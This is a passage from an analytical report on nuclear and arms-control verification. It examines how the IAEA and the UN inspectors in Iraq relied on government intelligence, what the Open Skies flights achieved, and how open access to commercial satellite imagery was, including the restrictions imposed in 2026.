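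Russia was the leading critic. The agency had described the new approach as "information-driven," and Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven," according to an article by Mark Hibbs for the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Amano acknowledged that members supported the basic idea but were asking "how far we should go." Russia mainly objected that information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective, Hibbs wrote in another Carnegie article (2014). Other governments doubted that the agency could vet so much data and wondered whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use on everyone.

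Russia's motives were at least partly political. Hibbs (2020) connects the quarrel over safeguards with growing tension between Washington and Moscow, which also disagreed about how dangerous Iran was. Russia had excellent intelligence of its own, so it was not complaining about being left out. But its objection, much like the one China and Pakistan had made in the test-ban talks, appealed to states that had none to offer.

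The IAEA (2014) answered with a longer document, arguing that safeguards were becoming more complex, that the agency needed the new approach to reach well-founded conclusions, and that the approach stayed within the existing legal framework. The secretariat also assured members that it would review outside information critically and reach its own conclusions. The General Conference of all members recorded assurances of this kind in September 2014. Russia was not satisfied, and its ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, raised the use of intelligence again at a safeguards symposium in October. Arms Control Law reproduced his speech in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014).

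The secretariat was right that it should use intelligence. The statute had always invited members to supply information, and an agency that ignored a warning about a secret plant would be of little use. But a promise to review each report carefully did not resolve the complaint about bias, because the agency can review only the reports governments decide to send.

Tariq Rauf, a former agency official, told Gevorgyan (2026) in an interview that governments that provide intelligence often insist on anonymity, so the accused state cannot question the source's motives or record. He also said that the agency by definition cannot verify intelligence independently and must find other evidence before it goes further. His claim that the agency cannot verify intelligence is too strong, given what it did with its radar image of Dair Alzour, but finding other evidence first is good practice.

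### False accusations and missing ones

Iran provides the best evidence that checking works. In 2018, Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared material from it with the agency. Inspectors took samples at one undeclared place in 2019 and asked to visit others. Iran refused, arguing that "merely forwarding some papers" based on fabricated intelligence did not entitle the agency to anything, as quoted in Russia in Global Affairs. In June 2020, the Board voted 25 to 2 to call on Iran to give access, with Russia and China opposed and seven members abstaining.

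Iran let the inspectors into two more undeclared sites later that summer. They had now sampled three, and all had traces of processed uranium. These samples are much harder to dismiss than the stolen papers, which a skeptic could call forgeries, because it is hard to explain how Israel would have known where to send the inspectors if Iran had never had uranium there.

Checking of this kind protects a state well against false accusations if it lets inspectors in. It does much less to expose a state that is hiding nuclear work but that no one accuses. North Korea, Syria and Iran had all hidden nuclear work, and all three were adversaries of the United States, so these cases don't show whether American or Israeli intelligence would have been as helpful about a friendly state.

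In its statement of March 1993, North Korea accused the agency of ignoring the nuclear ambitions of South Korea and Japan. The charge was mostly propaganda, but in 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium with lasers in 2000. The matter came out when South Korea reported the laser experiments under a new and stricter safeguards agreement, and no government is known to have tipped off the agency. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, and the Board did not report South Korea to the Security Council. The agency could not open a similar investigation in Israel, whatever evidence another state supplied, because Israel never joined the NPT and nearly all its nuclear work is outside safeguards.

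States that supply intelligence also choose when to share it. The United States provided its pictures of Yongbyon while it was pressing North Korea to accept inspections, and when the waste sites there could still be inspected. It withheld its evidence about Syria's reactor until well after Israel had destroyed it. Both choices made sense for American policy, but they also determined when the Board could debate each case.

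The agency can reduce this dependence by buying more images, taking more samples, and studying trade and scientific publications. These methods apply equally to friends and enemies of the great powers. But they work best in countries that are fairly open, and the hardest cases have been countries that are not.

### Iran after the strikes

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, largely because Iran had not explained the uranium at the undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack, bombing nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since. A new war began on February 28, 2026, and damaged nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

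Before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard measure. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the estimate still dates from June 13, 2025, and that the agency cannot establish how much of the uranium is left, what form it is in or where it is.

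The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never seen the plant. The agency did not need intelligence to learn that it existed, because Iran declared it in 2025.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on November 19 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran also cited an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear program (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors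 had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

Iran's safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections because of a threat, and neither did North Korea's in 1993. But Iran's fear is easier to understand than North Korea's was. If inspectors found the uranium and reported its location, Israel or the United States could bomb it, and one of the governments pressing hardest for inspections has already attacked the sites.

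Commercial satellite images can show damage to a building or trucks at the entrance to a tunnel, but not how much uranium is inside. American and Israeli intelligence may know more. If either government announced that Iran had moved its uranium to a new site, the agency could buy images of it and ask Iran about it. Without access to the site, the agency could not take the kind of samples that settled such questions before, and most of its members would have to decide whether to believe a country that had recently been at war with Iran.

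## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Inspectors in Iraq between 1991 and 2003 depended on foreign intelligence even more than the IAEA did in Syria and Iran. This dependence caused problems twice. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used a UN inspection body to spy on Iraq for their own purposes. In 2003, the United States and Britain went to war over weapons that did not exist, on evidence that most governments could not check.

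After the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and any missile with a range over 150 kilometers. The IAEA handled the nuclear program, and the council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Inspectors from both bodies could go anywhere in the country. To make Iraq comply, the council banned other countries from buying Iraqi oil, though from 1996 Iraq could sell some through a UN-controlled account. Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that people had expected such harsh sanctions to make Iraq declare everything quickly. Instead, Iraq denied having any biological program, and at first it denied having a nuclear one too.

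### What UNSCOM borrowed

UNSCOM began without an approved budget and had to borrow most of what it used. Governments lent it nearly all its staff, paid their salaries and supplied much of the equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM. Inspection teams flew to Iraq by way of Bahrain, where they attended briefings before each mission and debriefings after it at an office called Gateway on an American base.

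From August 1991, UNSCOM also used an American U-2 spy plane. Unlike the U-2 flight that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960, these flights had a UN mandate. According to *Aerial Surveillance Means*, an Iraqi account, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden, notified Iraq of the flights by letter and warned that he would insist on them if Iraq refused. UNSCOM set up a small unit to store the photographs and do simple analysis, so that inspectors could plan their visits. The United States and France provided other overhead pictures, which UNSCOM could not yet buy commercially.

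Later in the decade, UNSCOM added five helicopters and about 150 cameras, which sent live pictures of factory equipment to a center in Baghdad, according to the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. UNSCOM also began to intercept Iraqi security units' radio messages, hoping to learn how they kept moving documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way. It needed help from governments to decode the messages.

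Intelligence from governments was most useful to the inspectors at the beginning. Blix recalled in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that several inspections in 1991 had followed up information from a government and helped expose important parts of Iraq's nuclear program. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors had always depended for their success on leads such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of such leads.

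The biological program was much harder to find, and aerial photographs were little help because it fitted inside ordinary laboratories. Inspectors noticed fresh paint in suspicious buildings but never caught anyone making weapons. They gathered enough evidence to press Iraq into admitting the program in 1995, and much more came out that August, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan.

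### The disclosures of 1999

On January 6, 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence for itself. Their sources were in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, according to the Arms Control Association. According to the Post's story, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Annan believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped gather intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government.

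American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their mission, as Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. They denied that UNSCOM had joined an attempt to overthrow Saddam. There was something to this defense. The security units that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam, so an intercept that revealed where a truck of files was going might also reveal where he slept. UNSCOM could hardly have collected one kind of information without the other. The United States had listened to these units' coded messages on and off for nearly three years, according to another Post article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

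Other allegations do not fit the by-product explanation. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the listening operation. He said UNSCOM had received no briefings on the results by the time he left. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, denied letting the Americans take charge. If Ritter was right, UNSCOM was by then taking the risks of a spying operation without learning anything from it.

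In March, the Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed to relay pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The antennas were meant to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. CBS News, summarizing the story, said the technicians were intelligence operatives. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and that the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly.

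The details are still uncertain. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that newspapers disagreed about which agencies took part and what methods they used. They also described reports that Washington had wanted the information for future bombing. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left. The military analyst William Arkin, quoted in Green Left's *Spies in UNSCOM*, linked the decision to strike Saddam's security apparatus to the "intelligence bonanza" from UNSCOM.

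For years Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and it had temporarily banned American inspectors. The accusations were a convenient excuse for obstruction, but they turned out to be partly true. Most of UNSCOM's multinational staff had no part in the spying, but they all lost credibility. The bombing would probably have ended the inspections anyway, but the scandal made it much harder to restart them under UNSCOM, which never returned to Iraq. For almost four years, governments without good intelligence services had no inspectors in Iraq to rely on.

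### UNMOVIC's rules

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Blix came out of retirement to lead it. UNMOVIC hired its own staff on UN contracts, bought most of its equipment and sent its inspectors through Cyprus instead of the American base. It could also buy commercial satellite images. According to the Washington Institute, it had an archive of 14,000 pictures, which its analysts could compare with new ones.

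Blix and ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, welcomed tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that "the traffic is one way." Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that in practice they probably did let a government know whether its tip had led anywhere. That seems reasonable, since an agency that never hears about its mistakes will keep making them. The important difference from UNSCOM was that inspectors no longer also worked for a national intelligence service.

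UNMOVIC still borrowed aircraft. American crews flew U-2s with UN markings where the inspectors asked, according to UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003). France also lent Mirages, Russia offered an Antonov, and Germany offered drones, so the inspectors would not have depended on one country's pictures for long. The U-2s and Mirages flew 16 missions before the war.

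### What the inspectors found

Inspections resumed on November 27, 2002. Blix thought Iraq had let the inspectors in mainly because American forces were gathering nearby. By the time the inspectors left the following March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations, some jointly with UNMOVIC (*Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General*, IAEA, 2003). The inspectors usually arrived without warning, and Iraq almost always let them in promptly.

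Blix was keen to receive tips because he reasoned that governments completely convinced that Iraq had banned weapons ought to know where some of them were. His inspectors checked around three dozen sites suggested by American and British intelligence, according to Arab News. They found no banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In an article published by the IAEA, Blix said only three of the sites yielded anything of interest: some nuclear documents, some missile parts and several empty chemical warheads. The documents, from a scientist's home, mostly concerned an attempt to enrich uranium with lasers before 1991 and contained nothing new.

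Britain gave UNMOVIC about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites, but inspectors fully visited only seven of those sites, according to the report of the Iraq Inquiry. Dawn reported that the United States began to provide what Powell called "significant intelligence" only weeks after inspections began. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for more specific information and considered what it received limited.

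Still, a run of empty sites should have made the intelligence suppliers less confident. British officials explained the empty sites by saying that the Iraqis had noticed which inspections followed intelligence and had tightened their concealment. This was possible, given what Iraq had done in the 1990s. But if an empty building counts as evidence of hiding, no inspection can show that the original tip was wrong.

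### Powell's evidence

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on February 5, 2003. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and described reports from defectors (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). Governments rarely reveal so much intelligence, but the United States chose what to show, and few people in the room could examine the rest.

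One photograph showed four bunkers at Taji, an ammunition depot. Powell said a security building and a decontamination truck beside one of them were sure signs of chemical weapons. In a second photograph, from December 22, the truck was gone and UN vehicles were arriving. Powell suggested that someone had warned the Iraqis. Blix replied nine days later that the two photographs were taken several weeks apart, and that Iraq had declared the depot and so would have expected inspectors to visit. He said the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine, and that his inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

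The recordings were also ambiguous. In one, from the day before inspections resumed, an officer worried about a "modified vehicle" and said, "We evacuated everything." In another, from January 30, headquarters told an officer to clear out scrap areas and look for forbidden ammunition. Powell took this as an order to hide weapons, but the army might have given much the same order if it was looking for forgotten ones. Ten days earlier, after inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads, Iraq had promised to search for more. A listener in the council chamber could not tell which explanation was right without hearing many more of the intercepts.

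Powell based his claims about biological weapons on four human sources. The main one, an Iraqi chemical engineer, described factories on trucks and railcars that could make germs for weapons. Powell said that Iraq had at least seven of them. UNMOVIC had already heard such reports, and its inspectors looked for places where the trucks might connect to water or power. Blix told the council on March 7 that inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories but no biological weapons factories (statement reproduced by Al-Bab).

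The IAEA could examine the nuclear evidence more thoroughly. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, 81 millimeters wide. Most American experts thought they were meant to be rotors for centrifuges that enrich uranium, but Iraq said they were for rockets. Powell asked why rocket tubes would need such precise dimensions, and why the specifications kept getting stricter.

In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (IAEA, 2003), ElBaradei explained that Iraqi engineers had set the tubes' original dimensions before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and a series of committees then changed the specifications. The IAEA used Iraqi design drawings, purchase records and committee minutes, along with interviews with the people involved, to conclude that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq would have had great difficulty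 adapting them.

Satellites had also shown new or rebuilt buildings at old nuclear sites, but inspectors went inside and found no sign of nuclear work. Blix later said in Deutsche Welle's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq* that "the satellites see the roofs" but not what is happening under them.

Powell did not mention another well-known claim, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which President Bush had alluded to in his State of the Union address a week before. Several governments gave the IAEA documents about a supposed sale, and IAEA experts compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of real letters from Niger's government. Blix, who was no longer at the IAEA, recalled that the experts took less than a day to see that the documents were false. ElBaradei told the council on March 7 that they were "not authentic," and the IAEA's April report called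 them forgeries.

The forgery did not disprove every report about Niger. A British review later found that the government had based its own claim on other sources and had not had the forged papers at the time. The IAEA said it could not conclude from one forgery that Iraq had never sought uranium. But the forged documents had passed among the intelligence services of several major powers before the IAEA, an international agency with access to genuine letters, exposed them.

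Powell was right about some of the missiles. Experts from several countries all agreed that one type, the Al Samoud 2, could exceed the 150-kilometer limit. Iraq itself had declared the missile, and one had flown 183 kilometers in a test, so the inspectors had firm data.

### After the invasion

The invasion began on March 20, 2003, two days after the inspectors left. The United States then sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large and mostly American team, to look for the weapons. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it and the IAEA received only the statement released to the public, not the group's interim report. The group published its final report in 2004. It found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, with no sign of a serious effort to restart the nuclear program. A few old chemical shells remained. Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities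 once sanctions ended.

In March 2005, an American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Nearly everything they believed about the mobile factories came from the chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence had questioned him, and the Americans relied on its reports without being able to check the source properly. Another of Powell's four sources was a defector whom American intelligence had labeled a fabricator in 2002.

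The commission also found that analysts had misread satellite pictures of suspected chemical weapons sites. They saw more activity and thought Iraq might be moving or making weapons, but the United States had started photographing the sites more often and would have seen more trucks even if nothing had changed. A foreign government that saw only the best pictures could not have spotted this error, because it did not know how many others the Americans had taken.

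### What other governments could test

The 15 members of the Security Council had very different means of judging the American case. Russia, China and France had reconnaissance satellites and large intelligence services. France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, told the council on February 14 that French intelligence had seen nothing to prove a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, according to Arab News' *Blix puts Washington's back against the wall*. Germany had no reconnaissance satellite, but it had the informant known as Curveball. Mexico, Chile, Angola, Cameroon and Guinea had little information beyond what the Americans, the British and the inspectors told them.

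Some Security Council members had good reasons to remain unconvinced. They could ask the inspectors, who had visited many of the sites in question, and judge whether Powell's conclusions followed from his evidence. Cirincione (2003), in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, argued that most countries heard plenty about Iraqi evasion but nothing new showing that the danger was urgent. A government could accept every photograph and recording as genuine and still prefer to let the inspections continue. After Powell spoke, several members asked for the inspections to continue, and France proposed strengthening them, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003).

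Independent intelligence could also be wrong. Blix told the council in February that many governments' intelligence agencies were convinced Iraq had banned weapons. He thought so himself until quite late. But the failed tips had weakened his faith in the intelligence by the time he spoke to Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that month. He warned Blair that it would be absurd if 250,000 soldiers invaded Iraq and found very little.

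In March 2003, the United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a resolution authorizing war because they could not get it through the Security Council. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. The inspectors had given the other members grounds for doubt, but those members could not stop two governments that preferred their own intelligence.

### Why access helped, and where it fell short

The inspectors corrected several claims, but they could not prove that Iraq had no weapons. To estimate what should be left, they took the amount Iraq had made or imported and subtracted what it had used in its war with Iran or destroyed. Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in 1991 without inspectors present and without complete records, so the inspectors could not account for everything. One document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. The gap might have been a hidden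 stockpile or just poor record-keeping.

Blix refused to assume either that Iraq had hidden weapons or that it had none. He told the Carnegie Endowment in 2004 that UNMOVIC could not rule out hidden weapons even in March 2003. He did not conclude that there were none until the end of May, after the occupying powers had questioned many scientists and offered rewards but found no weapons. A few more months of inspections might have reduced the doubt considerably, but probably would not have satisfied a government that wanted certainty.

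Inspectors also need intelligence. In 1991 Iraq was hiding large programs, and tips from governments and defectors helped expose them. By 2003 there was little left to find, so the inspectors were useful mainly for showing that many of the tips were wrong. They could do both jobs because they were on the ground. The IAEA kept studying satellite images while its inspectors were shut out from 1998 to 2002, but it did not consider the images a substitute for having inspectors in Iraq. Iraq also resumed work on banned missiles during those years.

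Few inspectors will ever have as much access as those in Iraq had. They could enter presidential palaces and private homes without notice, question scientists and copy company records, and the American army was waiting across the border in case Iraq refused. The Security Council had imposed these powers on a country that had just lost a war, and UNMOVIC doubted that other inspection bodies would receive them.

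## Open Skies flights and commercial satellites

Few countries will ever accept inspections like those in Iraq. But from the 1990s, states without spy satellites had two new ways to look inside other countries. The Open Skies treaty let them fly aircraft over their neighbors' territory, and companies began to sell them detailed satellite images. Both turned out to depend heavily on the great powers' cooperation.

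### Flights by invitation

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but Moscow refused. The idea returned at the end of the Cold War, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on March 24, 1992. It took effect on January 1, 2002, and eventually had 34 parties, including the United States, Canada, Russia and most of Europe.

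Each party had to accept a set number of flights a year and could make the same number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Turkey, 6 for Romania and 2 for Portugal. No country could make all the flights over another. Spain, for example, had to accept four, and no country could make more than two of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

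The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice and submitted a route when its team arrived. The host could suggest changes for safety, but it could not close any part of its territory to keep something secret. The team had to finish within 96 hours of arriving. A country without a suitable aircraft could borrow one or use the host's.

The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, infrared sensors to 50 centimeters and radar to 3 meters. A 30-centimeter image is sharp enough to identify a vehicle. Other parties could examine the equipment in advance to check that it stayed within these limits. Aircraft could fly below clouds that would block a satellite's view. However, three days' notice of a flight gave the host country time to hide a missile launcher.

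After an Open Skies flight, both the observing and the observed country received copies of the pictures, and any other treaty party could buy copies for the cost of reproduction, according to the encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies*. Portugal could therefore study Russian bases in pictures from a German flight without sending an aircraft. Since Russia had the same pictures, it could hardly call them forgeries, though it could still dispute what they meant. In *Harnessing transparency potential for missile non-proliferation*, Kubiak (2021) counts 1,517 flights from 2002 to 2019, or about 84 a year.

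### Why the two largest members left

The United States learned little from Open Skies flights that it could not learn from its satellites, which took sharper pictures and needed neither permission nor notice. It valued the aerial pictures mainly because it could show them to allies and to Ukraine without revealing how good its satellites were. Romania and Norway had no such satellites, and for the treaty's first decade the flights gave them sharper pictures than any company could sell.

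Neither side always followed the rules. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania. The Russian defense ministry said that in February 2016 Turkey refused a Russian flight over areas near Syria and over NATO air bases.

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo complained about Kaliningrad and said Russia appeared to be using pictures from the flights to choose targets for conventional missiles in the United States and Europe. The complaint about Kaliningrad was fair, but the one about targeting was weaker, because Russia had its own satellites and could buy pictures of American power stations and ports.

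The American withdrawal took effect that November. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. The easy sharing of pictures, which had helped small states most, meant those allies might pass theirs to Washington. Moscow asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not. Russia withdrew in 2021, citing concerns about data handling as well as the American decision, according to GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

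That left 32 parties, mostly European countries that have little to hide from one another. They can still practice the procedures and keep their aircraft ready in case Russia returns. But the flights over Russia, which mattered most to its smaller neighbors, stopped about two months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### Pictures for sale

France launched its first SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold the images. The Soviet Union soon offered sharper images, with a resolution of 5 meters. Kubiak dates the use of commercial images for security research to 1987, when the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs studied Soviet military and nuclear sites on the Kola Peninsula, just across Norway's border. In 1999 the American Ikonos became the first commercial satellite with a resolution below 1 meter.

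American rules later allowed companies to sell pictures with a resolution of 50 centimeters and then 25, according to slides by Morić from Princeton University. The table combines his figures with more recent ones from the trade publication Payload and *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026).

| Company | Home country | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | United States | 30 centimeters |
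| Airbus | France | 30 centimeters |
| BlackSky | United States | 35 centimeters |
| Planet | United States | About 4 meters for daily coverage, with sharper pictures to order |
| Umbra | United States | 16 to 25 centimeters (radar) |
| Space42 | United Arab Emirates | 25 centimeters (radar) |

At a resolution of 4 meters, a car is only about one pixel long, but Planet photographs most of the Earth's land every day, so an analyst can see when a new road or a large hole appears. Morić calculated in 2022 that commercial satellites with cameras that had a resolution of 5 meters or better passed over an average place in the northern hemisphere less than six hours apart. For radar satellites the gap was under two hours. Those averages apply only if a customer can buy images from every company, which has not always been possible.

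A single satellite picture from Airbus costs a few hundred dollars, according to *Blind Spots*, a 2026 article in the Columbia Journalism Review. At $300 each, daily pictures of 100 sites would cost about $11 million a year. Sweden or Brazil could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a poor country or a research institute. The processing center of France's proposed satellite agency would have cost more than twice as much to run, even in 1980 prices.

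### The silo fields in the Chinese desert

In the summer of 2021, researchers outside government found three large fields of missile silos under construction in China, which until then had only about 20 silos for its long-range missiles. American officials had been warning of a Chinese nuclear buildup but had published little evidence of it.

The researchers already had a good idea of what a new Chinese silo looked like, because Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had spotted a new type at the Jilantai training area in 2019. By February 2021 he had counted 16 silos there. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, searched Planet's pictures of other Chinese deserts for similar construction.

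Near Yumen, in Gansu province, Eveleth found about 120 nearly identical building sites, arranged in a grid roughly 3 kilometers apart. Large domes covered many of them, as at Jilantai. At sites without domes, sharper pictures showed crews digging round pits. There were also trenches, apparently for cables, and what looked like an unfinished control center. The regular spacing, the pits and the match with Jilantai made silos by far the best explanation. The Washington Post published the discovery on June 30.

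Matt Korda, who later proposed the silo-opening scheme with Morić, found the second field near Hami in Xinjiang. He and Kristensen described it on July 26. Domes stood over at least 14 sites, and workers had cleared the ground for 19 more. From the outline of the grid, they estimated that the field would have about 110 silos, most of which did not yet exist. On August 12, Rod Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a third field, with some 30 silos, near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia.

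Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen sites were the start of a wind farm. Anyone who doubted either explanation could order new satellite pictures and watch the work continue, which no outsider could have done when American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983. The US Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

The commercial satellite pictures could not show how many silos would hold missiles, since China might have planned to leave some empty as decoys. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, but researchers using the pictures had no good way to check this estimate.

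### A shared center in Spain

A government that buys satellite pictures still needs people who can interpret them. The Western European Union's satellite center, which became the European Union Satellite Centre in 2002, was meant to help with this. It works from an air base at Torrejón, near Madrid. The center buys commercial pictures and receives some from member states' military satellites. Its analysts write reports for the EU's foreign policy staff and for member governments.

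This gives Latvia or Malta access to specialists it would struggle to employ on its own. The center does much of what France wanted from the first stage of its international agency, but for a group of countries that mostly trust one another, which makes it easier to decide who may see a picture. Governments outside the EU seldom see the center's reports, so the reports are less useful for persuading them. The countries that own the military satellites still decide which of their pictures to provide.

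### Licenses and large customers

Since 1992, an American company has needed a government license to operate an imaging satellite. The license includes a provision called "shutter control," which lets the government order the company to withhold pictures for national security reasons. As of May 2026, according to CJR, the government had never formally used it.

The US government has restricted access to commercial satellite images both by buying them and by law. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time over the country on Ikonos, then the commercial satellite with the sharpest images. American law also limited the sharpness of commercial satellite images of Israel. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, the government relaxed that limit from 2 meters to 40 centimeters only after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight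 countries already sold sharper images than the old limit allowed.

In March 2025, the United States abruptly suspended Ukraine's access to an American government platform that supplied unclassified commercial satellite pictures, paid for by Washington. The suspension came as President Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. It lasted only days, and Ukraine had other sources, including a Finnish company's radar satellite that a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022. But the Ukrainian army had to plan for the possibility of losing its main supplier of pictures again.

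Governments under attack can have good reasons to want restrictions on satellite pictures. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit the distribution of pictures of its territory because it feared Russia was using them.

### The restrictions of 2026

In the first days of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, journalists used commercial satellite images, many of them from Planet, to report damage to American bases in the Gulf. They also used the images to show that an American strike had probably hit an elementary school, killing 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

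On March 6 Planet announced a four-day delay on new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On April 4 it began withholding everything taken since March 9 for as long as the war lasted, though it would consider releasing pictures case by case. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to do the same, as Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Vantor said the government had not contacted it but that it was applying its own restrictions.

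Planet said it worried that Iran would use the pictures to choose targets. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved this problem, and he suspected the real reason was embarrassment. A two-week delay would have protected most things that move, and older pictures already showed the buildings. A longer delay could have kept Iran from learning whether its strikes had worked, but Iran had its own pictures and was publishing them.

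The Washington Post used those Iranian pictures to count the damage. Its reporters identified the locations shown in 128 of them and checked 109 against pictures from Copernicus, the EU's civilian satellite program, according to Kelevitch. They also searched older Planet pictures for damage that Iran had missed. They found 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. Determined outsiders could therefore still check an official account, but it took them until May, and their best evidence came from one of the countries at war.

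In July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since March 9, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026), a Russian-language report from Israel. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), an opinion piece in the New York Times, described a blackout that had lasted for much of the year. Ballinger, who uses satellite pictures to study wars, explained that companies listen to the American government because it is their biggest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. By late November, Planet had still restored only part of its Middle East coverage, and the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence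 for a new plan to regulate companies that work with the government.

Europe was only a partly independent alternative. The EU's Copernicus pictures are free and normally appear within hours. In July, as American operations against Iran resumed, the EU announced a delay on pictures of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, but cancelled it two weeks later. In October the investigative group Bellingcat found that pictures of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been arriving more than 24 hours late since March. The European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which areas they covered, AFP reported in *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

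A one-day delay does little harm to treaty verification, because a silo takes months to build. The long American blackout was more serious. A government relying on Planet to watch a missile base in Iran would have had a gap of almost four months in its record, and the archive was released too late for anything the government had needed to know in April.

When American companies stopped selling pictures of some places, Chinese companies quickly offered them, said Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce. In May, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. A customer shut out by one country can now often buy from another, which was impossible in 1978. But if the only pictures of a disputed site come from a Chinese company, the customer has to consider what the Chinese government would like customers to see.

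### Buying a satellite instead

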